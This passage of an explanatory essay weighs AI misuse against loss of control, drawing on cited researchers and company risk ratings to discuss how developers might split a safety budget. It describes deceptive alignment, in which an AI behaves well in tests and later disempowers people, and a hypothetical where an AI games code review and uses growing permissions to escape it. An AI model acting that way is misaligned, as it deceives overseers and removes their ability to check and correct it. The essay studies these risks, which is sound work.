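The case for giving misuse priority is that criminals and governments have already used AI to cause deliberate harm. Some people have also tried to commit mass murder without AI, and they mainly lack the ability to succeed. Loss of control, by contrast, requires a very capable and badly misaligned model, as well as a failure to stop it. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for it, although models were improving in relevant areas.

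That judgement was based on evidence from before December 2025. The incidents of 2026 showed that models could do more outside their permitted limits than many people had seen before, but not that a model could permanently escape control. The lack of a past disaster is also weak reassurance about a danger that would appear only with more capable systems.

People who prioritize misalignment often argue that societies have police, courts and public health services to deal with human attackers, but no comparable experience with a highly capable AI that resists control. Shah and colleagues are most concerned about "deceptive alignment", in which an AI pursues a long-term goal it knows people do not want and deliberately disempowers them to achieve it. Such a system might behave well during tests and act differently later. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, developers reward an AI for writing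 code that reviewers accept. It learns to value acceptance over good code, and uses its growing permissions to avoid review altogether.

Societies' experience with human attackers may protect them less than this argument assumes. Shah and colleagues themselves expect AI to strain the institutions that guard against misuse, because it could give one person the expertise and labour of a large workforce and help attackers avoid detection. Defences also take time to adapt.

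Companies' risk ratings do not resolve the dispute. In October 2025, Bowman and colleagues called the risk of misaligned actions contributing to a catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible". In February 2026, Anthropic used almost the same words for the risk that individuals or small groups would use its models to make known biological or chemical weapons. The ratings covered different models and kinds of harm, and neither included a number, so readers cannot tell from them which risk was larger.

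Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many alignment techniques increase the risk of misuse. If they are right, a company that worked only on making its models obedient could reduce the risk of losing control of them but increase the risk of misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend making models harder to manipulate, using control methods that limit harm from an AI that may be misaligned, and above all good governance. Shlegeris would add that neither side of this dispute pays enough attention to people who already have power.

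Tests of dangerous abilities, protection of model files, secure testing and monitoring help against both misuse and loss of control, so they are a sensible first use of a limited budget. Developers then have to choose how to spend the rest, for instance on more investigators to find malicious customers or more researchers to study why models ignore restrictions. For models already on sale, the record of actual harm supports hiring investigators. The case for hiring researchers grows as companies give models more autonomy, because a company that waits for clear evidence of deceptive alignment may get it from a system it can no longer stop.
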